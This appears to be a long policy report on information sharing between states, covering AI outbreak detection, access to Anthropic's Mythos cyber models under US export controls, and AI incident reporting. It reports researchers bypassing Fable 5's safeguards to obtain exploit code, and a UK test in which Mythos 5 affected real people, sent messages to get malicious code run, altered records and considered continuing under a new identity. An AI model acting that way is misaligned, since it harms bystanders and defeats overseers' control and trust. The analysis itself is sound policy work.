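| A report would bring losses and little help | A prompt reward that depends on reporting | Payments that are late or much smaller than the lost trade |
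| Sharing would expose sources or commercial secrets | A body that can protect them | Information that harms only the state that holds it |
| The government fears how its neighbors will react | A small group with regular contact | Countries outside the group can still impose restrictions |

These remedies can interfere with one another. A government gains little from reporting confidentially if ProMED publishes the same news that evening. Rewards and outside detection work better together, because a government that expects exposure anyway can at least collect the reward by reporting first.

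None of the four would do much about a government that stays silent for domestic reasons, as Turkmenistan's probably did, and none removes the penalty for reporting. Madhav and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on the conditions that would justify travel or trade restrictions, to avoid punishing countries for early reports as they punished South Africa over Omicron. Governments have often ignored WHO's border advice, so such an agreement would probably need stronger enforcement than the IHR have.

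## Would AI that detects outbreaks make governments more willing to share?

AI makes outbreaks easier to spot from outside a country, which should make them harder to hide. Governments will probably report more readily when a detector uses information they don't control, such as foreign news or tests on travelers. But many of the earliest signs of an outbreak are in clinic records and laboratory results, and a government that fears being penalized for reporting can refuse to connect those to anyone else's system.

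### From input to alert

WHO uses a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) to monitor around 15,000 public sources, including news sites, social media and scientific papers, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. Software sorts the items into more than 600 categories, such as diseases and public health measures, and picks out place names so analysts can see the items on a map. *Public health round-up* reported that WHO launched a second version with more AI in October 2025. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty group, says the new version can search by meaning as well as by keyword and can transcribe radio broadcasts, which should help in places with little written news.

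People still decide which items matter. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight trained staff at South Korea's disease control agency screen items every day. They check anything suspicious against other sources and sometimes write to an embassy or to another country's IHR focal point.

EIOS uses only public information, so it can watch a country without its government's consent, though it finds less where journalists and doctors can't speak freely.

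Other detectors use records from routine care at clinics. A typical one counts the patients with, say, fever and bleeding in each district and raises an alarm if the count exceeds the number expected for the season by a set amount. In Zambia, for example, health workers have entered patients' symptoms in a mobile app, according to TechRadar's *How can AI help stop the next global disease outbreak*. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's Africa office says that Congo reports weekly on priority diseases through a regional platform that 43 countries use. During the Ebola outbreak, laboratory results have also gone into a shared database that national and regional teams can see the same day. All of this requires the cooperation of the government, which can stop sending the data.

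A third method is to sequence the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travelers, and use software to look for known pathogens or their unfamiliar relatives. Sampling a city's sewers requires local permission, but a country can test arriving passengers, or the waste from their planes, without asking the country they came from. The US CDC has collected nasal swabs from volunteers at American airports since 2021.

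| Input | Who holds the data | Can it run without the affected state's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| News and online text | Publishers, broadcasters and internet companies | Yes, but the state may censor its own media |
| Clinic and laboratory records | Hospitals, laboratories and health ministries | Usually not |
| City wastewater | Local utilities and laboratories | Usually not |
| Travelers and aircraft waste | The country where they arrive | Yes, if enough people travel there |

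### How well the detectors work

Most published tests of EIOS used the version before the 2025 upgrade. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, tested it at Germany's national public health institute over two weeks in July 2023. The institute's team reported 20 signals of possible health threats abroad. A selection of 56 sources in EIOS contained 15 of them, and the officer on duty had to screen 1,138 articles, or about 76 per signal. A colleague who screened more than 1,000 sources in parallel caught one more signal and found signals a median of half a day earlier, but had 35,546 articles to check.

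EIOS missed four signals altogether, all from restricted official channels such as the European Union's early-warning system. Scanning the news therefore did not replace what governments told one another in private. EIOS may also catch a smaller share of threats than these figures indicate, because nobody could count the threats the German team missed.

South Korea's agency collected 99,945 items through EIOS between June and October 2023. Its staff judged 2,844 worth checking and identified 425 events that might threaten the country. Kim and colleagues found that the agency had spotted eight events 5 to 41 days before WHO posted them, or 20 days on average.

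That average makes EIOS look faster than it was. It leaves out seven other events that the agency learned about from WHO's restricted site, six of which involved animal or bird flu viruses. Identifying a new flu virus requires a laboratory, so a reporter can't spot one the way they can notice a crowded hospital. The average also compares EIOS with the date of WHO's posting, and a government may have notified WHO well before that.

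*Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt long lead times. In the earlier studies it cites, systems like EIOS ranged from one day behind official reports to 20 days ahead. Slow official reports make any detector look fast, and a very early news item may concern a different outbreak. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which such systems detected only 9.2% of seasonal flu outbreaks within a four-week window.

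Shen and colleagues, one of whom works for WHO's epidemic intelligence department, propose measuring instead the time from the first genetic evidence of a pathogen in a country to the first rise in that country's routine case counts, since an alert after that rise adds little. For the Omicron variant of COVID-19, the median across 117 countries was 28 days, so a good detector could have given up to about a month's warning. They doubt that the method would suit Ebola, which causes few cases but severe symptoms.

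Koua says epidemic intelligence has cut the time needed to detect an outbreak in Africa from seven days to two, and that 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region now use EIOS. Those two days can't always be counted from the first infection, as Ebola in Congo showed in 2026. AI can find a report of strange deaths in a mining town only after somebody has written or broadcast one. WHO still wants every country to be able to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours by 2030, according to Down To Earth's *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours* (2026). Kluberg and colleagues found a median of 20 days for earlier outbreaks.

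Published accuracy figures for clinic-record systems vary widely. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) combined 34 studies of systems that use clinic records, telephone hotlines, community reports and other sources. About 36% of alerts were real, but the plausible range is 14% to 66%. About 95% of alerts from a system in Yemen were real, compared with about 6% from one that looked for Ebola in Sierra Leone. These numbers are only a rough guide to modern AI. Most of the studies date from 2020 or earlier, a single person selected and graded them, and one table contains the words "Conversation History", apparently left over from a chatbot.

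Tests on travelers can reveal diseases that local laboratories miss. For *Using European travellers as an early alert to detect emerging pathogens* (2007), Guerin, Grais and colleagues asked 17 European countries for their records of a dangerous form of dysentery from 1990 to 2002. The 16 that replied reported 263 cases, of which 178 had a recorded place of infection, most often Senegal. The records showed the disease in West Africa in 1992, seven years before anyone published a report of it there. One infected traveler was enough to show that the disease was present abroad, because Europeans almost never caught this form at home.

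The seven-year lead is measured against scientific papers, which typically appeared two years after the events they described, so local doctors may have known earlier. The method also depends on who travels, so it would work well for a beach resort in Senegal but far less well for a gold mine in Ituri or for Turkmenistan, which few foreigners visit.

### Why most alarms may be false

Real outbreaks are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector checks 100 districts every day and wrongly flags a healthy district 0.1% of the time. In a year it raises

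100 × 365 × 0.001 = 36.5

or about 37 false alarms. If the country has one real outbreak that year and the detector catches it, roughly 1 alarm in 38 is real. If the country has one outbreak in ten years, the figure is 1 in 366.

A health ministry could cope with 37 alarms a year, which is fewer than one a week. But the alarms would cost the country far more if the detector published them and other countries reacted. If each alarm brought a tenth of the penalty for a confirmed outbreak, the false alarms would cost the country more than three and a half times as much as the real outbreak. The government could avoid these losses by cutting off the detector's data, but not by being honest.

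Other countries might instead learn to ignore the alarms. The detector would then do little harm, but it would not expose a hidden outbreak either, because the government hiding it could dismiss the real alarm as another mistake.

A dispute in Tanzania in September 2019 shows how an unconfirmed alarm can lead to travel warnings, although no AI was involved. WHO heard unofficially about a suspected Ebola death in Dar es Salaam. The government said there was no Ebola, but WHO complained publicly that the government had not shared clinical details or the results of its investigation. Britain and the United States then warned their travelers. No outbreak came to light, so Tanzania may have suffered for a false alarm that it could have cleared up by sharing more.

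Confirming alarms before releasing them makes false public alarms much rarer. Suppose a team tests patients in every flagged district, and its laboratory wrongly confirms 1 in 100 false alarms and correctly confirms 9 in 10 real ones. The country then has a false public alarm about once in three years instead of 37 times a year, and a confirmed alarm has about a 70% chance of being real. But testing causes some delay and misses one real outbreak in ten, as Congo's first laboratory tests missed Ebola in 2026.

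If only the government can confirm an alarm, a government that wants to hide an outbreak can keep saying that its tests are incomplete. Letting a foreign or regional laboratory confirm the alarm would stop the government from delaying confirmation this way, but the laboratory would need samples, which states are often less willing to share than news. Confirmation also doesn't reduce the penalty for a real outbreak, and may increase it by making the alarm more believable.

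### Evidence that detection encourages reporting

In the reporting model, a credible detector should make reporting pay, because it raises the chance that others will discover a hidden outbreak.

The best evidence for this comes from the Americas. PAHO (2025) examined 17 countries whose officials it had trained to use EIOS between 2019 and 2023. In the year after training, the share of health events that governments were the first to detect and report rose from 68% to 85%. PAHO also grouped the countries by how much they used the system. Its percentages imply that the groups were very small:

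| Use of EIOS after training | Approximate number of countries | Share of events first reported by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 4 | 73% → 89% |
| Moderate | 3 | 35% → 75% |
| Occasional, as needed | 5 | 94% → 100% |
| Minimal | 3 | 80% → 74% |
| None | 2 | 50% → 33% |

Frequent users also reported faster, in 11 days instead of 14. Officials may have decided to report first because they could see what the world was reading, or EIOS may simply have helped willing officials hear about outbreaks in their own provinces. The data fit both explanations, but the second seems at least as likely because these governments were already first to report most events. Countries also chose how much to use EIOS, so the most frequent users may have been improving for other reasons.

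Animal health offers a more direct example. Governments report animal diseases to the World Organisation for Animal Health. Paolo Tizzani of that organisation says that information from EIOS now leads to roughly 10% to 15% of official reports of exceptional events. In these cases, a public source apparently reported the event before the government did. The governments had something to lose, because animal diseases also lead to trade bans. However, Tizzani's statement is a testimonial in WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* and does not show how many governments refused to report.

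China's large COVID-19 wave in the winter of 2022–23 shows how a government less willing to share responded to outside detection. In December 2022 its health commission stopped publishing daily case counts. Italy tested passengers on two flights from China to Milan and found that 38% and 52% were infected. More than a dozen countries soon required tests for travelers from China. The Chinese government called such rules politically motivated and retaliated by suspending some visas for South Koreans and Japanese. But in mid-January, after WHO had repeatedly asked for more data, China announced nearly 60,000 COVID-related deaths in hospitals since early December. The wave was already public knowledge, so this case is better evidence about sharing numbers than about admitting to an outbreak.

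### Evidence that states will guard their data

A government that expects a detector to expose it can also try to weaken the detector. It might keep its health data inside the country, run its own AI and send the alerts only to national officials, or dispute what foreign systems find.

Countries have shown no general reluctance to use EIOS. The number of WHO member states using it rose from more than 110 in October 2025 to more than 125 a year later. Uptake was once much patchier in WHO's Western Pacific region, where only five countries had joined by December 2023, according to Kim and colleagues. China was one of the five, so a history of late reporting does not prevent a government from joining.

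Joining EIOS is weak evidence that a government is willing to share, though. A member gets a better view of public information and doesn't have to contribute its hospital records. Even a very secretive government might want to use the system to watch its neighbors, or to learn what outsiders already know about its own outbreaks.

Rules on where health data must stay are a closer test, because clinic records are the data a government can withhold. Since 2018 China has required health organizations to store their large medical datasets on servers in the country and to get a security review before sending them abroad. Australia, which isn't known for hiding outbreaks, has barred operators of its national health-record system from keeping patients' records overseas since 2012. Both rules predate the recent advances in AI and mainly reflect concerns about privacy and national security, so they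 aren't evidence that governments are trying to escape AI detectors. But they still keep a foreign detector from simply copying the records.

The Kenyan court order against sharing data with the United States shows that sending health data abroad can be unpopular and legally risky even after a government agrees to it. allAfrica's *WHO Launches 5-Year Strategy for Faster Health Threat Detection* (2026) says WHO will help countries share health data securely. This help addresses the worry about sending data abroad, but not the fear of a travel ban.

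China offers stronger evidence that a country can have good detection without sharing what it finds. One study that Zhang includes found that China's automated national system caught about 93% of outbreaks of hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. But Wuhan kept early COVID-19 cases out of the national reporting system, so more AI in Beijing would not have found them. The national government later withheld some of what it did know.

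Neither prediction has clearly proved right so far. When outsiders hold the data, as with news and travelers, detection seems to make governments more likely to report outbreaks, though the evidence is modest. When the government holds the data, better AI may make it less willing to share routine data that it used to consider harmless. Outsiders could once learn little from a weekly table of fever cases, but a good model might find an outbreak in it before the ministry does.

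### Can the data stay at home?

Engineers can partly address concerns about sovereignty by sending the analysis to the data. The ministry keeps patients' records on its own computers and runs a program sent by an outside body such as WHO. Only the result leaves the country, for instance that a district has three times as many fever cases as expected. England's OpenSAFELY platform does this for medical research. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the platform runs it where the real records are stored, and staff check the results before releasing them. The Africa Group's proposal for sharing pathogen data follows the same principle.

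A related method, federated learning, trains one model on many countries' records without pooling them. Each country trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's internal settings. A coordinator averages the changes and sends out an updated model for the next round.

These methods largely solve the custody problem. No foreign company gets a copy of the records, and the government can end the arrangement by refusing the next request. They can also satisfy many laws that require data to stay in the country. Privacy is harder to guarantee, because researchers have shown that the model changes sent back can sometimes reveal parts of the data behind them. Operators can add random noise to the results or withhold small counts, but early warning often depends on small counts. A rule against releasing any number below eight would have hidden the deaths of the four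 health workers in Mongbwalu.

Analyzing data locally and sharing only the result doesn't remove the penalty for reporting, because an importer can ban a country's meat on a credible report of an outbreak without seeing any patient records. Local analysis may even leave a government more exposed, since a standing connection could release the result before ministers have discussed it. But if the ministry must approve each result, it can withhold the ones that show an outbreak.

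A delay could help with both problems. The ministry would see each alarm first and have, say, 48 hours to investigate and add its findings before the alarm went to WHO automatically. This would give an honest government time to correct mistakes and prevent a dishonest one from stalling indefinitely. But governments would have to give up the power to decide when to report, which states have refused to do in every version of the IHR. Those most likely to hide an outbreak would be the least likely to sign. A reward for connecting, such as priority access to vaccines, might persuade some governments that expect few outbreaks or already report them.

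Each side also has to trust the other's part of the system. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the ministry ran the program on all its records or left out a hospital with awkward ones. The ministry can't easily confirm that the program looks only for outbreaks, when the same records might show how many soldiers are sick or how badly a province's hospitals are doing. It also has to trust whoever sets the alarm threshold, because that person decides how often the country comes under suspicion.

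Publishing the code helps, and OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of the jobs it runs. But a large AI model is much harder to inspect than a short program that counts fever cases. Regional laboratories could test each new version on old outbreaks before it goes into use, and a ministry with its own engineers could keep an earlier version running if it distrusted an update. Many ministries have no such engineers, so they could keep every patient record on their own computers and still depend on a foreign supplier for the model that interprets them.

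## Will states rely on defensive AI that another country controls?

Allied governments will probably use a foreign AI model to find flaws in their software whenever they can get one, but in 2026 they learned that access can end suddenly. In June the US government barred foreigners from the two strongest models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received an offer of access days earlier, but officials did not confirm that it had a model to test until September. Anthropic's early partners included almost no one from poorer countries.

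### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as crash a machine or read private files. The software's maker has to find the mistake to fix it, just as an attacker has to find it to use it. A model that is good at finding these mistakes therefore helps both, and a request to examine code can look the same whoever sends it.

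Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by April a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also work out how to exploit many of the flaws.

A software fix protects only the computers that receive it. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an article from the British policy institute Chatham House, describes a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The worm used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly known about for years and kept for its own spying. Governments have reason to consider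 this when deciding whether to rely on American cyber defense.

On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It let a chosen group use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Eleven companies and foundations, all American, joined at launch, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and fixing the flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be short.

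Under selective access, a private company chooses who gets protection first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this access a new center of power in the industry.

### Europe asks for access

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and published an evaluation in April, while the European Union had to wait. That spring OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, offered the European Commission access to its own cybersecurity model. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once its AI enforcement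 powers began in August. Those powers let the Commission demand a model to evaluate it, but they would not entitle a European power company to use the model on its own software.

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, and Anthropic then invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. *Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, reports that the two sides also had to settle how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model. This is a version of the disclosure dilemma, because a model can check private software only if the owner gives it access, and the results list the owner's weak points. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to watch for misuse.

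On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was giving about 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a *Financial Times* list of 15 countries, of which only India isn't rich. Japan is on the list, but the announcement doesn't show whether any Japanese bank got access, because Anthropic named no organizations and the industries it highlighted were power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

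### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, has filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering both models. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that other businesses might also need to control any internal tool that automatically sent requests to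 such a model, if foreign staff could use it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing with Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected defenders and Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The United States bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
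| 26 June | The United States lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations |
| 30 June | The United States lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a verification program with three levels of access |

By Anthropic's dates, Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, though news reports describe a shutdown of two or three weeks and some date the suspension to 13 June. Approved American organizations were allowed to use Mythos 5 again after 14 days. Foreign partners waited longer. The controls ended on 30 June, but that did not automatically restore their access, and Anthropic was still working with the government on when to let them back in.

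Some early users kept their access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names the American companies Cisco and Dragos among them and says that ENISA lost its access. ENISA had probably not begun using the model, since one of its officials said in early June that the agency had no active access.

### Was the order justified?

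According to Anthropic, the directive gave no details of the national security concern. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anonymous sources suggested another motive, which was concern that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the gap in Fable's safeguards.

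Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that, in its tests, weaker models could find them too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the order took a useful tool from allies without denying China the ability that had caused the alarm. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and on 12 June officials could not be sure that the same trick wouldn't unlock something worse. InfoQ (2026) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks said the government hoped for a quick fix and a return to general release.

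More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, soon asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports. Many of these companies use or sell such models, so they had their own reasons to object. But the order did restrict access by nationality rather than by risk, so it stopped a European official from using the models to defend a power grid and would not by itself have stopped an American criminal from misusing them.

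Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless work. The company promised to give the US government early access to important new models, to notify it quickly of serious ways to bypass the safeguards, and to share reports on attackers before publishing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to change the list of approved Mythos users and to bring back the license requirement, according to The State of AI. The US government therefore has earlier warnings and more control over the model than it had before the dispute.

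### What allies did next

Semafor reports that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated to depend on decisions in Washington. At the G7, governments tried to renegotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the cooperation that they and the United States would need in a crisis.

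Europe's clearest response was a plan to use foreign models more safely. The Commission and ENISA are drafting a blueprint for access to advanced AI and planning a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it had earlier received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). This testing at one agency does not yet protect hospitals or power stations.

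Several governments and public institutions were developing their own models before the June order, so those efforts can't be counted as responses to it. In February 2025 the EU announced a fund for very large AI computing centers, with a target of €20 billion. South Korea chose five teams to develop national models that August. Swiss universities released a working model, Apertus, in September 2025, but it was not built to match Mythos at finding flaws. Chatham House thinks the next advance of this size is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China.

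Buying from a second American company gives a state little protection against a US government order. On 26 June, the day the US government let some users return to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved.

### Who has access in late 2026

Access is now much wider than in April. Since 21 August, Anthropic's large business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't instruct the model directly, so they can't ask it to plan an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company is also helping security firms build the model into their own products in this way.

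Direct use requires vetting. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since 6 October:

- Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers who investigate attacks and check flaws.
- Red Team Access is for organizations, including government teams, that test defenses by imitating attackers.
- Specialized Access is for organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Existing Glasswing members move to this level.

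Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, so Washington has a say in which foreign organizations qualify. Since September 2025 the company has also refused to serve businesses that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they operate.

An ally may also get a model only after a better one exists. In September ENISA had Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September, and Britain's institute reportedly lacked the new version too. The October program may have closed this gap, because all three of its levels include Mythos 5.1 and later models. The gap can matter because a new version can be much better than the last. Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 90% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, up from 78% for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

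### Who hears first about weak encryption

Banks, hospitals and governments around the world protect their data with the same few encryption methods. A weakness in one method endangers everyone who uses it, and whoever learns of the weakness first can repair their own systems or read other people's messages.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the main US standards, but they expect it to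 improve. Experts in any country could read the papers and judge for themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI handled another set of findings differently, telling the US government about weaknesses in cryptography and restricting access to the details. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

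Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the published lattice results were separate from unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster move to newer encryption, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain could evidently tell the two sets of findings apart, but its statement doesn't show when it learned of the unpublished ones or whether it saw the details. Governments that received only the public advice can still replace old encryption sooner, but they can't verify the discoveries or decide which of their systems to fix first.

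The government that heard first also has mixed motives, because the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack such codes. They strengthened the standard against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli researchers published it around 1990. The stronger design protected everyone who used the standard, but for more than 15 years American officials knew of a method that outside designers apparently did not.

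In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The IBM case shows that such a discovery can stay secret for years, but this will probably be harder once several companies have models that can find the same weakness. A short delay while engineers prepare repairs is easy to defend, but a long one mostly helps the governments that already know about the weakness.

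### How this differs from virus sharing

Indonesia had viruses that vaccine makers needed, and feared its people would not get the vaccine. With Mythos, the United States controls the finished product, and a country without access has no comparable input to withhold. It can still offer a market, and the EU can use its regulatory powers. Chatham House suggests countries negotiating as a group could appeal to the companies' need for stable systems and customers who trust them.

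The benefits of defensive AI spread more easily than those of a vaccine, because anyone can copy a software fix at almost no cost. When a Glasswing partner repairs a web browser, a hospital in Jakarta can install the repair even if no one in Indonesia has used Mythos. Such repairs don't help with software that only one country uses, such as a ministry's own tax system. A fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it in more danger for a while.

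Defensive AI is also easier to take away than a vaccine, which a country keeps once it arrives, whatever the supplier's government decides later. Mythos runs on computers controlled by Anthropic and American cloud companies, so a foreign user could lose access in the middle of a job.

### Narrow or wide access?

The argument for restriction is strongest when users would have direct access to a model without filters. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and each new user is another possible leak. If similar models will soon be common, even a delay of a few months may let defenders repair the most important software first. But restriction only delays wider access. Chatham House argues that controls on valuable technology never fully stop it from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release does not slow the research behind it.

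Supporters of wide access point out that a few hundred organizations cannot repair the world's software. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers will need the best tools. Google has reported that one criminal group has already used AI to find a flaw in its software. Computer networks also cross borders, so a poorly protected supplier abroad can give an attacker a way into a well-protected company. But wider access will achieve little where nobody has time to fix the flaws the model finds.

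Giving users the results but not the model avoids much of this conflict. A hospital can receive fixes while the company keeps control of what the model does, but the hospital's government has no guarantee that the fixes will keep coming.

### Allies, rivals and poorer states

Allies will probably keep using American models, as ENISA's return in September suggests. The safest use is looking for flaws in advance, because losing access would only delay that work. Relying on a model to run a power grid's live defenses would be much riskier unless the operator had a replacement ready. A written promise of notice before any cutoff would make deeper reliance more reasonable, although a company's promise could not have overruled the June order, which took effect immediately.

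Rivals would have little reason to rely on Mythos even if Washington allowed it. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use the model in operations against adversaries, and few governments would show their private software to a company that does that. China can use its own models and still install the fixes that Glasswing partners make to shared software. Tighter American controls would give China more reason to develop those models.

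The price of access has become less of an obstacle for poorer states. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third of the price per unit of text that Anthropic announced for Mythos Preview in April. A shortage of skilled staff may matter more, as it does in disease surveillance, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and install it without breaking anything. Some countries already prefer China's openly available models. A government can run such a model on its own computers, where no foreign official can switch it off, and may reasonably accept weaker performance in exchange.

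## Will states warn each other about AI incidents?

Some laws now require companies to report AI incidents to regulators, but outside the European Union almost nothing requires one government to tell another about them. Other countries depend largely on what companies and testers choose to publish. In 2026 companies published a good deal, including incidents that their victims had not noticed. But they also decided when to look, what to count and which details to leave out.

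### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a law that has governed the most advanced AI models since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents", including disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

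| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most powerful general models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring or power grids | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
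| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The duties for general models already apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed those for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

These deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident. The IHR have the same weakness.

### Where the reports go

The EU's AI Act requires a national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system to notify the European Commission immediately, through an alert system that the member states share. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun, so nobody can judge how well this works. The Act also allows, but does not require, the EU to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

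SB 53 lets California's emergency office pass incident reports to the federal government but has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments. The office must consider trade secrets and national security before it shares anything. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary without company names, which will come too late to serve as a warning.

AI has no equivalent of the convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest. It requires its parties to exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline.

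Other international bodies mostly share research. The United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, the EU and five others founded a network of government AI institutes in November 2024, without China. Its members compare ways of testing models and have run tests together. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarize AI research once a year. It also created a yearly dialogue between governments. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has the job of passing on urgent warnings.

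American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement created a channel for reporting incidents.

Britain came closer to warning other states when its AI Security Institute published a report in August 2026 on tests of Mythos 5, the American model described in the previous section. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 test runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. According to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, the model sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. When someone challenged these actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity.

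The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so its report exposed its own methods as well as another country's product. But finding dangerous behavior is the institute's job, and the model did not belong to a British company. The report is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would be as open about its own industry.

### A test for incidents that matter abroad

If governments did want to warn each other, they would need to decide which incidents to report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a test for this. An assessor works through eight steps:

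1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
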